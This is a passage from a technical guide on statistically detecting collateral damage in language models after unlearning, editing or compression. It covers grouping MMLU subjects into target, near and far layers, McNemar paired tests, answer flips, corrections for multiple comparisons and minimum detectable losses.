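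They also asked multiple-choice questions, which are closer to MMLU, but only for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after unlearning with gradient ascent. This method trains the model to predict the forget texts worse, and here it was used without a retain loss to preserve the model's other behavior.

| Questions about | Before | After | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forget set | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 |
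| The same topic | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 |
| Other topics | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 |

The near and far losses are surprisingly similar, so most of the near loss here was probably general damage that the method did everywhere, and the extra 0.7 points may well be chance. Subtracting the far loss from the near loss gives an estimate of the damage specific to the neighbouring topic. If near subjects fall by 4 points and far subjects by 3, a larger retain set on that topic would address only the 1-point difference, and a gentler update is the more promising fix. If far subjects hold steady, the larger retain set is more promising.

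**Choosing by hand.** The tester can sort the 57 subjects into those whose questions require the knowledge to be removed, those whose questions share concepts and vocabulary with it, and those whose questions do neither. Subject names are an unreliable guide. According to the list of tested concepts in Hendrycks and colleagues, college medicine includes some sociology, and security studies, which MMLU classes as a social science, covers weapons of mass destruction. Reading about twenty questions from every doubtful subject helps, as does having a second person sort the list independently.

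For the removal of hazardous biology, such as instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, the result might look like this:

| Layer | Subjects | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Target | No whole MMLU subject; a separate test of hazardous questions | – |
| Near | Virology, medical genetics, college biology, high school biology | 720 |
| Doubtful | Anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, professional medicine, nutrition, human aging, human sexuality, security studies | 1,750 |
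| Far | The other 45 | 11,572 |

No MMLU subject is a target here because most people would want the model to keep ordinary virology knowledge. If the aim were to remove all virology, it would become a target and move to the top row. The doubtful subjects have their own row because including them in the near group would dilute a local loss, and including them in the far group would make general damage look worse than it is. A 30-point loss in virology lowers the near score by 6.9 points, but lowers the full average by only 0.35. High school biology supplies 43% of the near group's questions, so the four subject scores still belong beside the group score.

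Baseline scores also matter for this choice. If the baseline model gets 30% on a near subject, its score can fall only about 5 points before it reaches the 25% expected from guessing. In the data of Xie and colleagues, most questions in abstract algebra and high school mathematics were answered incorrectly by more than half of the models, while no question in marketing was. A far group full of mathematics may therefore look undamaged because a weak model was already scoring close to guessing on it.

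**Choosing by text similarity.** The tester can also sort subjects with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tester averages the lists for the forget set and for each subject, then ranks the subjects by how far their averages are from the forget set's. When Su and colleagues tried to predict collateral damage before unlearning, this distance was the strongest of the 80 predictors they used.

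The prediction is far from perfect. On the Llama model, the ranking from measures of this kind alone correlated at 0.35 to 0.60 with the ranking of the actual damage, depending on the unlearning method. All 80 predictors together reached 0.54 to 0.59. Elsewhere the paper reports correlations of up to 0.93 for the full set, apparently under the same procedure, so the size of the full set's advantage is unclear. Unlike RMU, none of the three methods works on a model's internal activations, and Su and colleagues warn that the pattern may differ for methods that do.

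The style of the text, as well as its topic, can affect the similarity ranking. High school history questions quote long passages, and professional law questions are long stories about disputes. The program should be given only the question and its options, because including the solved examples and the line naming the subject would make all the questions in a subject look more alike. A person should then correct the program's ranking.

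With both methods, the groups have to be settled before anyone sees the modified model's results, and saving a dated list is enough to record them. With 57 subjects, a few will fall by several points through chance alone. Someone who chooses the groups afterwards can, without meaning to deceive, put an unwelcome drop in the target layer, where it counts as success.

### When part of a loss was intended

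Real subjects don't fit neatly into layers, a limitation that Su and colleagues acknowledge for their own design. A few virology questions may ask for exactly the knowledge that the unlearning was meant to remove. If a share $q$ of a subject's questions belongs to the target, and accuracy falls by $d_T$ on those and by $d_R$ on the rest, then

$$\text{loss in the subject} = q\,d_T + (1-q)\,d_R.$$

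Only $d_R$ measures collateral damage. Suppose 20 of the 166 virology questions belong to the target. The baseline model gets 16 of them right and the modified model gets 5, the number expected from guessing. Across all of virology, the modified model gets 17 fewer questions right, a drop of 10.2 points. Eleven of those losses are on target questions and were intended. The other six are among the remaining 146 questions, so the collateral loss is 4.1 points, less than half the drop in the subject score.

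To separate the two, someone has to label each question, again before the results are in. A person who knows the field could perhaps label a near group of 720 questions in a day. If reviewers disagree about some questions, the tester can compute the collateral loss with and without them and report the range. If the range is wide, the target was probably not defined clearly enough to judge the unlearning.

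Model editing raises the same issue on a smaller scale. An edit that makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also change its answer to a question about which country the tower is in. If MMLU contained that question, the new answer would be wrong under the official key, even though the edit had worked. Few edited facts will appear in MMLU, so a text search for the edited names can usually identify any affected questions in minutes.

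### A grid of subjects

A single unlearning run cannot show whether a subject's score fell because the subject is close to the target or because it is fragile. In a 2023 forum discussion, one participant suggested finding out by unlearning each MMLU subject in turn and testing the model on all 57 each time. The results would form a grid with a row for each unlearned subject and a column for each tested subject. Ideally, each row would have 25% for the unlearned subject and the baseline score for every other subject. The unlearning method would use only the subject's solved examples and validation questions, about 32 on average, and the test questions would be kept for evaluation. It would therefore have to remove a whole field of knowledge using only a small sample, as it must when nobody can list every dangerous fact.

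The proposal also included a score. If accuracy on the unlearned subject is $x$, the strength of the unlearning is

$$\min\left(\frac{1-x}{0.75},\ \frac{x}{0.25}\right),$$

which is 1 at chance level and lower on either side, because a model that scores well below chance must still know something about the right answers. For every other subject, with accuracy $a$ before and $b$ after, retention is

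$$\min\left(\frac{1-b}{1-a},\ \frac{b-0.25}{a-0.25}\right),$$

which is 1 if nothing has changed and 0 if the model is down to guessing. The score for one row is its strength times its mean retention, and the final score is the mean over all rows.

This score has several weaknesses. A method that does nothing to a model with 70% in every subject gets a strength of 0.4 and perfect retention, so it scores 0.4. If one near subject then falls from 70% to 40%, its retention is 0.33, but the mean over 56 subjects is still 0.988, so the score dilutes a local loss just as the ordinary average does. Both gains and losses lower retention, so random movement in either direction looks like damage. In subjects where the model is close to guessing, small changes in accuracy move retention a lot. A drop from 30% to 27%, which is three questions out of 100, gives a retention of 0.4.

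The grid is more useful than the score. Su and colleagues filled a similar one for their ten Wikipedia topics. The diagonal was consistently the most damaged, but removing some topics caused wider harm than removing others, and some topics were damaged more than others regardless of which one was removed. Someone who sees the high school chemistry score fall after a biosecurity run would want to know whether it also falls after the model unlearns European history.

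A full MMLU grid needs 57 unlearning runs and has 3,249 cells. The person who proposed it wondered whether 57 subjects were too many and whether some were too broad. Three or four rows would be enough for most practical questions: the real target, one neighbouring topic, one distant topic, and the invented topic that serves as a null run.

The participants disagreed about how far the results would apply to real cases. One wanted to use the grid to check whether removing biotechnology also harmed mathematics and physics. Another expected dangerous knowledge to consist of small parts of a field that could be removed without much harm to the rest. Unlearning whole subjects can't settle this, because removing all of virology is cruder than removing a few methods from it. A method that damages neighbouring subjects in the grid might do less harm with a narrower target, or it might do more, because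 the knowledge to keep would be closer to the knowledge to remove.

### Choosing between groups, subjects and distance

The right division depends on how well the change matches MMLU's own boundaries.

- **Official groups** are suitable for comparison with published results and for changes without a topic, such as compressing the weights. They should not be the only evidence after a change that has one.
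- **Subjects**, sorted into target, near and far, are the best default for unlearning a topic that MMLU covers. The tester reports the near and far scores first and lists all 57 subjects with their question counts.
- **Distance from the target** is better when the change has no home among the subjects, as with a batch of edits about athletes, cities and television series. The tester ranks all 14,042 questions by their similarity to the closest edited fact, cuts the ranking into ten bands of about 1,404 questions, and compares the losses from band to band.

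For ROME, the overlap $b^\top k'$ introduced earlier may be a better measure of distance than text similarity, because the size of the unintended shift depends on it. The tester can compute this overlap for the words in each question and rank the questions by its size. Two questions whose wording looks unrelated may have similar keys inside the model, and only this ranking would put them in the same band.

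## Telling a loss from chance variation

A four-point fall in a near subject may be collateral damage or chance variation. To tell which, the tester has to estimate how much scores vary by chance. A good estimate requires the model's answers to individual questions as well as the subject scores.

### Two sources of chance

Much of the recent work on this problem builds on *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar ones. The mark on question $i$ is $s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$, where $x_i$ is the model's average mark over many attempts at that question and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of a single attempt. For a score averaged over $n$ questions, the variance (the square of the standard error) is

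$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \overline{\sigma^2}}{n}.$$

$\operatorname{Var}(x)$ depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty, and $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the variance due to chance in the model's answer to a question, averaged over all questions. They correspond to the data noise and prediction noise described earlier.

If the model writes its answers with some randomness, both the choice of questions and luck in answering add noise to the score. Asking every question several times and averaging the results reduces only the noise from luck in answering. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the score's variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

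Letter scoring always takes the most probable letter, so the same model gives the same answers every time, apart from rounding, and only the variation between questions remains. That variation is larger than if the answers were sampled, because a question on which the model gives the right letter a 60% probability earns a full mark instead of an average of 0.6. In Miller's calculation for true-or-false questions, the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang found much the same on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where sampling with less randomness made the data noise (variation between questions) larger than the prediction noise (randomness in answering), but hardly changed the total.

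Miller's alternative is to score each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct letter. This score is less noisy, but it measures confidence as well as knowledge, so it could fall even if the modified model gives all the same answers. After an unlearning method such as RMU, which lowers confidence, it is worth reporting alongside accuracy but shouldn't replace it.

Variation between questions matters even when both models answer the same ones, because a claim that a model has lost knowledge of virology is about virology in general, not just the 166 virology questions in MMLU.

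### The standard error of a score and of a difference

For marks of 0 and 1, the standard error of a single score with accuracy $p$ is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If the tester has only two scores, the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}$, or about 1.4 times that of one score. The table gives both standard errors in points for a model with 60% accuracy. The last column shows the gap that two equally good models would stay within 95% of the time if each answered its own set of questions.

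| Questions | For example | One score | Unpaired difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | computer security | 4.9 | 6.9 | ±13.6 |
| 166 | virology | 3.8 | 5.4 | ±10.5 |
| 3,000 | one official group | 0.9 | 1.3 | ±2.5 |
| 14,042 | the full test | 0.4 | 0.6 | ±1.1 |

By this standard, a four-point fall in virology could easily be chance, and even a ten-point fall would be doubtful. The standard is right for a reader who has only the published scores, but it overstates the uncertainty in a before-and-after test because it treats the two scores as independent. They are related, since both models get mostly the same questions wrong. The LM Evaluation Harness reports a standard error for each score, and combining two of these as if the scores were independent overstates the uncertainty in the same way.

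### Lost and gained questions

A paired comparison looks at each question separately. Let $b$ be the number of lost questions, which the model got right before the change and wrong after it, and let $c$ be the number of gained questions. Give every lost question the value 1, every gained question −1 and all others 0. The average of these values is the loss in accuracy, $(b-c)/n$. Their squares are 1 for every changed question, so the average square is $(b+c)/n$. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which gives a standard error of

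$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If the change did no harm, losses and gains should be about equal. The last term then disappears and the standard error is $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. Dividing the observed loss by it gives McNemar's test, which dates from 1947:

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

$z$ depends only on the questions on which the models disagree, not on the total number of questions. If $z$ is above 1.64, a harmless change would produce a loss at least this large less than 5% of the time. That threshold is for a one-sided test, which looks only for losses. A tester who would also report a gain as a finding needs a threshold of 1.96.

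With few changed answers, the exact form is safer. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend it for checking whether compression has damaged a model. If the change was harmless, each changed answer is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so $b$ behaves like the number of heads in $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin. The chance of at least $b$ losses, called the p-value, is

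$$p = \frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}\sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}.$$

If a model loses nine questions and gains two in a 100-question subject, the formula for $z$ gives 2.1, which corresponds to a p-value of 1.7%, but the exact p-value is 3.3%. Four losses and no gains give an exact p-value of 6.3%, and five losses give 3.1%, so a loss cannot be significant at the 5% level if fewer than five answers changed.

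The paired test is more sensitive because small modifications leave most answers unchanged. Kübler and colleagues take 10% as a typical share of answers that change when a model is compressed. At that rate, the standard errors of the difference in the table would fall by more than half, from 6.9, 5.4, 1.3 and 0.6 points to 3.2, 2.5, 0.6 and 0.3.

Readers who don't have the individual answers can use the standard error of a single score as a rough estimate of the paired standard error of a difference. In Wang's measurements on more than 100,000 pairs of models, the two were usually close when each model answered each question once. At 60% accuracy, this estimate assumes that 24% of the answers changed. Most of Wang's pairs are separately developed models, so the estimate is probably too high for a model and its own edited version. If only 6% of the answers changed, the true standard error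 would be half the estimate.

Wang also found that in paired comparisons, random variation in a model's answers to the same question usually outweighs the variation between questions. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming tasks, two models at about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired test and by 8 in a paired one. Averaging many answers per task lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points. Testers can therefore gain a lot from repeated runs when they use written answers, but not when they use letter scoring, which leaves nothing to average.

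### When the same loss means different things

In a hypothetical test, a baseline model answers 984 of 1,640 questions correctly. Two modified versions of the model each have a net loss of 23 correct answers, or 1.4 percentage points.

| | Light change | Heavy change |
|---|---|---|
| Lost questions | 60 | 300 |
| Gained questions | 37 | 277 |
| Share of answers changed | 5.9% | 35.2% |
| $z$ | 2.3 | 0.96 |
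| Exact p-value | 1.3% | 18% |
| 95% range for the true loss, in points | 0.2 to 2.6 | −1.5 to 4.3 |

Neither loss would be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison, which has a standard error of 1.7 points. The paired test detects a loss after the light change, because a harmless update would rarely turn 60 right answers wrong and only 37 wrong answers right. It shows no clear loss after the heavy change, although that model differs far more from the baseline. The 95% range for the heavy change runs from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 4.3, so it would be wrong to report that the model is undamaged.

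In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) studied this pattern in compressed models. They used the term "flips" for answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Including changes from one wrong option to another would raise their MMLU flip rates by about 43%. When they compressed Llama2-13b chat to 4-bit weights with GPTQ, its MMLU accuracy fell by 0.14 points, but 6.5% of its answers flipped. On the full test, that is about 900 flips and a net loss of about 20 correct answers.

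Gains nearly match losses, which is puzzling because only one of the three options a wrong answer can change to is right. Dutta and colleagues explain this with the top margin, the gap in probability between a model's two most probable options. A small disturbance can swap the two if the margin is narrow, and margins are narrower when the model is wrong. For Llama2-70b chat, the average margin was 0.76 on questions it got right and 0.43 on those it got wrong. A 4-bit compression changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. About half of the changed wrong answers became right, more than the third expected from random choice, presumably because the right option was often the second most probable.

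Balanced flips can therefore come from many near ties, with little knowledge lost or gained, but near ties can hardly explain the heavy change in the example. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) estimates how many losses guessing alone would cause. With four options and an accuracy of $a$ before and $a'$ after, about $(1-a)/3$ of the questions are lucky guesses before the change, and a share $1-a'$ of those are answered wrong afterward. For the heavily changed model, this comes to 91 losses and 91 gains, which leaves 209 losses and 186 gains that need another explanation.

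Unlearning probably didn't teach the model 186 answers. The gains more likely come from a new preference for certain answer letters, or from a difference in the prompt or the chat template, so the tester should check the settings before interpreting the score. The formula predicts about 91 losses for the lightly changed model too, but that model had only 60. This is because the formula assumes that a model guesses afresh each time, while under letter scoring a lightly changed model mostly repeats its old guesses.

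Researchers disagree about how much flips matter in themselves. Dutta and colleagues found that, among larger models, those with more MMLU flips tended to do worse on MT-Bench, the conversation test. The 4-bit version of Llama2-70b chat scored 0.8 points lower on MMLU and 0.4 points lower on MT-Bench's 10-point scale, and followed instructions less reliably. Dutta and colleagues regard flips as a warning that a model now behaves differently, which may or may not affect a particular use.

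Kübler and colleagues object that answers change even when nobody has altered the model. They tested Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 questions, after changing the hardware or the number format. The last column shows $z$, calculated from their counts with McNemar's formula. A positive $z$ indicates a loss.

| What changed | Lost | Gained | Answers flipped | $z$ |
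|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same command again) | 0 | 0 | 0% | – |
| One GPU instead of eight | 68 | 83 | 1.3% | −1.2 |
| Older GPUs (A100) | 79 | 104 | 1.5% | −1.8 |
| Model in an 8-bit format (FP8) | 407 | 443 | 7.1% | −1.2 |
| Attention and its cache in an 8-bit format | 479 | 393 | 7.2% | 2.9 |
| 4-bit weights | 712 | 532 | 10.3% | 5.1 |

The two 8-bit versions flipped almost the same share of answers, but only one lost accuracy. A rule that rejects any model that flips more than 5% of its answers would have rejected both. A rule that ignores any loss under two points would have passed even the 4-bit version, which lost 1.5 points.

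The flip share is still worth reporting beside $z$, because $z$ indicates whether accuracy fell, while the flip share measures how much the answers changed. A null run provides a baseline for the flip share. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a paper on compressing decision models, one earlier group reports only the flips beyond those caused by restarts, batch changes and different serving software. The same subtraction would suit MMLU.

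A reader can also use the flip share to test a published result without seeing individual answers. If $d$ is the reported loss and $f$ the share of flipped answers, then the model lost $b = n(f+d)/2$ questions and gained $c = n(f-d)/2$. The 4-bit version of Llama2-70b chat lost 0.78 points with 5.65% flips, so it must have lost about 451 questions and gained 342. That gives a $z$ of 3.9, so the drop is almost certainly real, though it may well be too small to matter. Dutta and colleagues call such drops negligible.

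### Testing only what the baseline got right

Some damage checks use only questions that the baseline model answered correctly, as Chen and colleagues did after their medical edits. Only these questions can show a loss, but the check then excludes every question that could show a gain, so $c$ is always zero and every changed answer counts as a loss.

If scored only on the 984 questions the baseline got right, the heavily changed model in the example would get 684 right and appear to have lost 30 points instead of 1.4. The same effect appears in the MMLU-Pro results for a real model, where the baseline got 4,519 questions right. On those questions alone, moving to older GPUs would look like a loss of 1.7 points and the FP8 version like a loss of 9.0, although both scored slightly higher than the baseline on the full test.

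The simplest remedy is to test all the questions and count the gains too. If only the selected questions are available, the tester can use a null run to see how much of the loss comes from the selection. This run needs to use the harmless update described earlier, because an identical repeat of the baseline would show no loss under letter scoring. If the real edit lowers the score on the selected questions by 9 points and the harmless update lowers it by 8, the content of the edit accounts for only about one point.

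McNemar's test can also compare those two updated models. In this case, $b$ is the number of questions that only the harmlessly updated model got right, and $c$ is the number that only the edited model got right. Nobody chose the questions to favor either model, so both have the same chance to do better.

With written answers, the baseline will have got some of the selected questions right by luck, so it would score below 100% on a second attempt. The tester can account for this by selecting questions with one set of baseline answers and measuring the "before" score with a fresh set.

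Selecting questions by stability avoids this bias but has a different risk. Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions whose marks hardly ever change, since these take compute to run and don't affect $z$. They ran the baseline ten times with some randomness and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This nearly halved MMLU-Pro and kept most of the flips caused by compression. For unlearning, it could remove the questions that matter, because a model may know a fact so well that it always answers the question correctly until an update erases that fact.

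### Fifty-seven subjects at once

Testing all 57 subjects at the 5% level produces about $57 \times 0.05 = 2.9$ false alarms if the change was harmless. If the subjects vary independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is 95%. A significant loss in just one subject is therefore weak evidence of damage, unless there was reason beforehand to expect a loss in that subject.

The true number of false alarms is often below 2.9, because many subjects have too few changed answers for the exact test to reach significance at the 5% level. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) ran 720 McNemar tests on 18 MMLU subjects to see whether assigning a persona to a model affected its answers. Chance alone could produce 36 significant results at the 5% level, but only five tests were significant, and two of them remained significant after correction.

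The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.088% for 57 subjects. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is slightly less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 5%/57, the next with 5%/56 and so on, and stops at the first that fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported losses. It compares the p-value at rank $k$ with $k \times 5\%/57$, finds the largest p-value that passes, and reports that subject and every subject with a smaller p-value.

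Suppose the five smallest p-values after a biosecurity unlearning run are as follows.

| Subject | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 0.04% | 0.088% | 0.088% |
| College biology | 0.12% | 0.089% | 0.175% |
| Medical genetics | 0.20% | 0.091% | 0.263% |
| High school biology | 0.30% | 0.093% | 0.351% |
| Anatomy | 2.00% | 0.094% | 0.439% |

Only virology is significant after Bonferroni or Holm correction, while the first four subjects are significant after Benjamini–Hochberg. The choice of correction can also make a large difference in real data. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) made 146 comparisons between topics and found 59 significant results before correction, 49 after Benjamini–Hochberg and 19 after Holm. Holm usually yields only a few more significant results than Bonferroni. In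 *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026), 1,400 of 1,798 significant results remained significant after Holm and 1,347 after Bonferroni.

These corrections raise the minimum detectable loss, so more real damage goes unreported. People who use them to compare models may overlook this drawback. When someone claims that a new model is better, a strict threshold makes the claim harder to support, but in a damage check it favours whoever made the change. Under Bonferroni, a 100-question subject with no gains would have to lose eleven questions to count as a loss.

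Naming the near subjects in advance avoids much of this problem. With four near subjects, the Bonferroni threshold is 1.25%, and the four biology and health subjects in the table with p-values below 1% would all meet it. In a 100-question subject, seven losses and no gains would be enough. Better still, the tester can pool the 720 near questions into one test, which needs no correction, and then use the four subject results to locate the loss. The tester can screen the far subjects with Benjamini–Hochberg and retest any flagged subject on fresh questions.

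The lower threshold is only fair if the list was written before anyone saw the scores. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a statistics library for model evaluations, points out that a correction has to cover every comparison made, including unreported ones.

Another option is the max drop test of Kübler and colleagues, which checks whether the largest drop among the 57 subjects is larger than chance would likely produce. The test computes $z$ for every subject and keeps the largest. Then it simulates thousands of harmless changes by tossing a fair coin for each changed answer, and counts how often the largest simulated $z$ is at least as high as the observed one. In their simulations, this test was best at finding damage in a single task, while pooling all the answers was best at finding damage spread evenly across tasks.

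The two tests gave different results for one of their compressed models, a version of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct with 8-bit weights. Across six benchmarks, it lost 577 questions and gained 549, for a pooled p-value of 21%. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lost 17 and gained only 4, and the max drop test gave a p-value of 1.4%. This may be a real loss on GPQA that is obscured by pooling the benchmarks, or it may be chance, since they tested 17 model versions and one result of this size would not be surprising.

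### When the standard error itself is too small

All of these calculations rest on assumptions that can make a result look more certain than it is. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using the normal distribution for small tests. They simulated scores on tests of up to 100 questions and found that, at 100, the usual 95% range contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They add that a large benchmark has the same problem if its parts are small, because each part needs its own analysis. This applies to MMLU's subject scores.

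The usual formula fails most visibly near the top of the scale. If a model gets 97 of 100 questions right, the formula gives a range of 93.7% to 100.3%, but accuracy can't exceed 100%. If the model gets all 100 right, the standard error is zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which gives 91.5% to 99.0% for 97 right answers and is available in standard software. A simple Bayesian calculation does about as well. It first treats every accuracy as equally likely, then updates on the number of right and wrong answers.

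A paired Bayesian interval is a recommended way to estimate the difference in accuracy between two models on the same questions. The code for it draws 10,000 possible pairs of accuracies, each with a correlation between the models. It weights each draw by how probable the observed answers would be under it, then computes the interval for the difference from the weighted draws.

The objection is weaker against McNemar's exact test, which doesn't use the normal distribution, but it does apply to the range reported with the test. For the subject with nine lost and two gained questions, the normal formula puts the true loss between 0.6 and 13.4 points. An exact calculation that treats the number of changed answers, eleven, as fixed gives a range from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 10.5. The normal formula works well for the official groups and the full test, which have thousands of questions,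 as Bowyer and colleagues accept.

The formulas also treat every question as a separate draw, but some MMLU history questions share a quoted passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller handles this by treating each set of related questions as a cluster. In the paired test, this means subtracting the gains from the losses within each cluster, squaring each difference, and replacing $\sqrt{b+c}$ with the square root of the sum of these squares. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, clustering tripled the standard error of a single score.

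Most MMLU subjects don't need this correction, but moral scenarios does. A single shift in preference can change dozens of answers there, and McNemar's test would count them as independent losses. Clustering can't help if the whole subject is in effect one cluster, so it is safer to report results with and without it.

The choice of test settings also adds uncertainty that the standard error leaves out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared the usual standard errors with ones that also cover the prompt wording and the choice of AI judge. In tests of safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Adding questions doesn't fix this, because it doesn't reduce the error from using a single prompt or judge.

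MMLU is much less affected, since it has an answer key and needs no judge. In Messing's analysis of 200 MMLU questions, prompt wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance, and average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% over four wordings. The usual 95% ranges contained the true accuracy 91% and 93% of the time in the two smallest tests. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which didn't ask for a letter, because many responses were cut off. Including it and counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised prompt wording's share of the variance to 70%.

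Even a small effect of prompt wording can matter on the full test, where the paired standard error is small. Using the same prompt for both models removes whatever affects them equally, but the modified model may be more sensitive to wording than the baseline. Suppose the measured loss has a standard deviation of 0.3 points across wordings. With 10% of the answers changed, the standard error over 14,042 questions rises from 0.27 to $\sqrt{0.27^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.40$ points. Averaging the loss over four wordings would reduce it to about 0.31. Adding questions under a single wording could not bring it below 0.3.

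## How small a loss the test can detect, and where to set the pass mark

A model can be damaged even when the test finds no significant loss. Suppose a change truly lowers a model's accuracy from 75% to 70% in a 100-question subject and alters 10% of its answers. The exact paired test would find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. With fewer questions, it would miss the loss more often, so a damaged model would be more likely to pass.

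### The minimum detectable loss

The minimum detectable loss is the smallest true loss that a test of a given size would usually reveal. By convention "usually" means 80% of the time, and statisticians call this percentage the test's power. At the 5% level, the tester reports a difference if the measured loss exceeds 1.96 paired standard errors. If the true loss were exactly that large, the measured loss would fall short of the threshold half the time. To clear it 80% of the time, the true loss has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it:

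$$D_{\min} = (1.96 + 0.84)\,SE_{\text{paired}} \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{f}{n}},$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that changed and $n$ is the number of questions. With the one-sided threshold of 1.64, the factor falls to about 2.5. The table uses 2.8 and gives the minimum detectable loss in points.

| Questions | For example | 5% of answers changed | 10% changed | 20% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
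| 100 | computer security | – | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| 166 | virology | 4.9 | 6.9 | 9.7 |
| 200 | a small random sample | 4.4 | 6.3 | 8.9 |
| 720 | the four near subjects for biosecurity | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| 3,000 | one official group | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 14,042 | the full test | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.1 |

One cell is empty because the formula gives 6.3 points, and a model that changes 5% of its answers can't lose more than 5 points. The tester won't know $f$ before running the modified model, but the harmless update from the null run gives a reasonable estimate.

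The formula also gives the number of questions needed to detect a loss of a given size, $n = 7.84\,f/D^2$. If 10% of the answers change, detecting a 2-point loss takes about 1,960 questions and detecting a 1-point loss about 7,840. A half-point loss would take more than twice as many questions as MMLU has.

Some real tests are less sensitive than the table suggests. In virology, errors in the answer key shrink the measured loss to between 32% and 56% of the true loss, so a model would have to lose roughly 12 to 21 points of actual knowledge before the test would usually detect it. On the full test, the uncertainty from prompt wording assumed earlier would raise the smallest loss the test would usually detect from 0.75 to 1.1 points.

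The full test can miss severe damage in one subject because the average dilutes it. A fall of 0.75 points in the overall score is a net loss of 105 correct answers, but a model that dropped from 75% to guessing (25%) in computer security would lose only 50. Scoring that subject's 100 questions separately would reveal the loss almost every time.

### Small samples in editing papers

Papers on repeated editing often use small samples because they test so many models. In *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared their method, GEdit, with four others on three models. They made 10,000 edits in sequence and ran MMLU after every 1,000, for a total of 150 runs. The full test would have required 2.1 million answers, so they used 200 questions.

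The paper reports that a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 62% before editing, 64% after 1,000 edits with GEdit and 58% after 10,000. With the other methods, scores fell to 10% within the first few thousand edits. The paper describes GEdit's performance as remarkably stable.

These scores are macro F1, not accuracy. For the letter A, F1 combines the share of the model's "A" answers that are right with the share of questions with the answer A that it gets right. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the four letters. If a model always answers "A" and the right answers are evenly spread, its F1 is 40% for A and zero for the other letters, so its macro F1 is 10%. The rival methods' 10% is therefore what a model that always gives the same letter would score, and its accuracy would be about 25%.

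Macro F1 can also rise when accuracy doesn't. A model with 62% accuracy whose errors are evenly spread has a macro F1 of 62%. If every wrong answer were "C", macro F1 would be almost 64% at the same accuracy. This is an extreme case, but it shows that the rise after 1,000 edits need not reflect any additional correct answers.

If accuracy fell by as much as F1, the drop from 62% to 58% would be a net loss of eight correct answers. The range for the true loss depends on how many answers changed.

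| Answers changed | Lost | Gained | $z$ | 95% range for the true loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (10%) | 14 | 6 | 1.8 | −0.3 to 8.3 |
| 40 (20%) | 24 | 16 | 1.3 | −2.2 to 10.2 |

After 10,000 edits, the second row is probably closer to the truth. The data are therefore compatible with both no loss and a 10-point loss, so they can't show that GEdit preserved the model's general knowledge. They do support the paper's main comparison, because a drop to the level of guessing is far too large to be chance, and GEdit clearly avoided it. A steady decline over ten checkpoints would be somewhat stronger evidence of damage than two scores, but if every checkpoint uses the same 200 questions, an unlucky draw affects them all. The sample is also too small to show which subjects lost accuracy, since it averages 3.5 questions per subject.

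*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also tracks F1 on five language tasks and reports that it falls to near zero within about 4,000 edits with four editing methods. On a yes-or-no task, a model that always answers "no" has an F1 of zero for "yes" but may still be right half the time, so papers that report F1 should also give accuracy.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, saved time differently, by testing only four of the 57 subjects, which they say represent MMLU's core categories. They applied 107 ordinary edits in sequence to Llama2-7b, and its score went from 36.9% to 36.8% with ROME and to 28.3% with MEMIT. Any four subjects have between 400 and 3,824 questions in total. If 10% of the answers changed, the upper end of the 95% range for ROME's loss would be between 1.1 and 3.2 points, depending on which four were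 used. The ROME result is good evidence against a collapse in those subjects, but damage in the other 53 would not show up.

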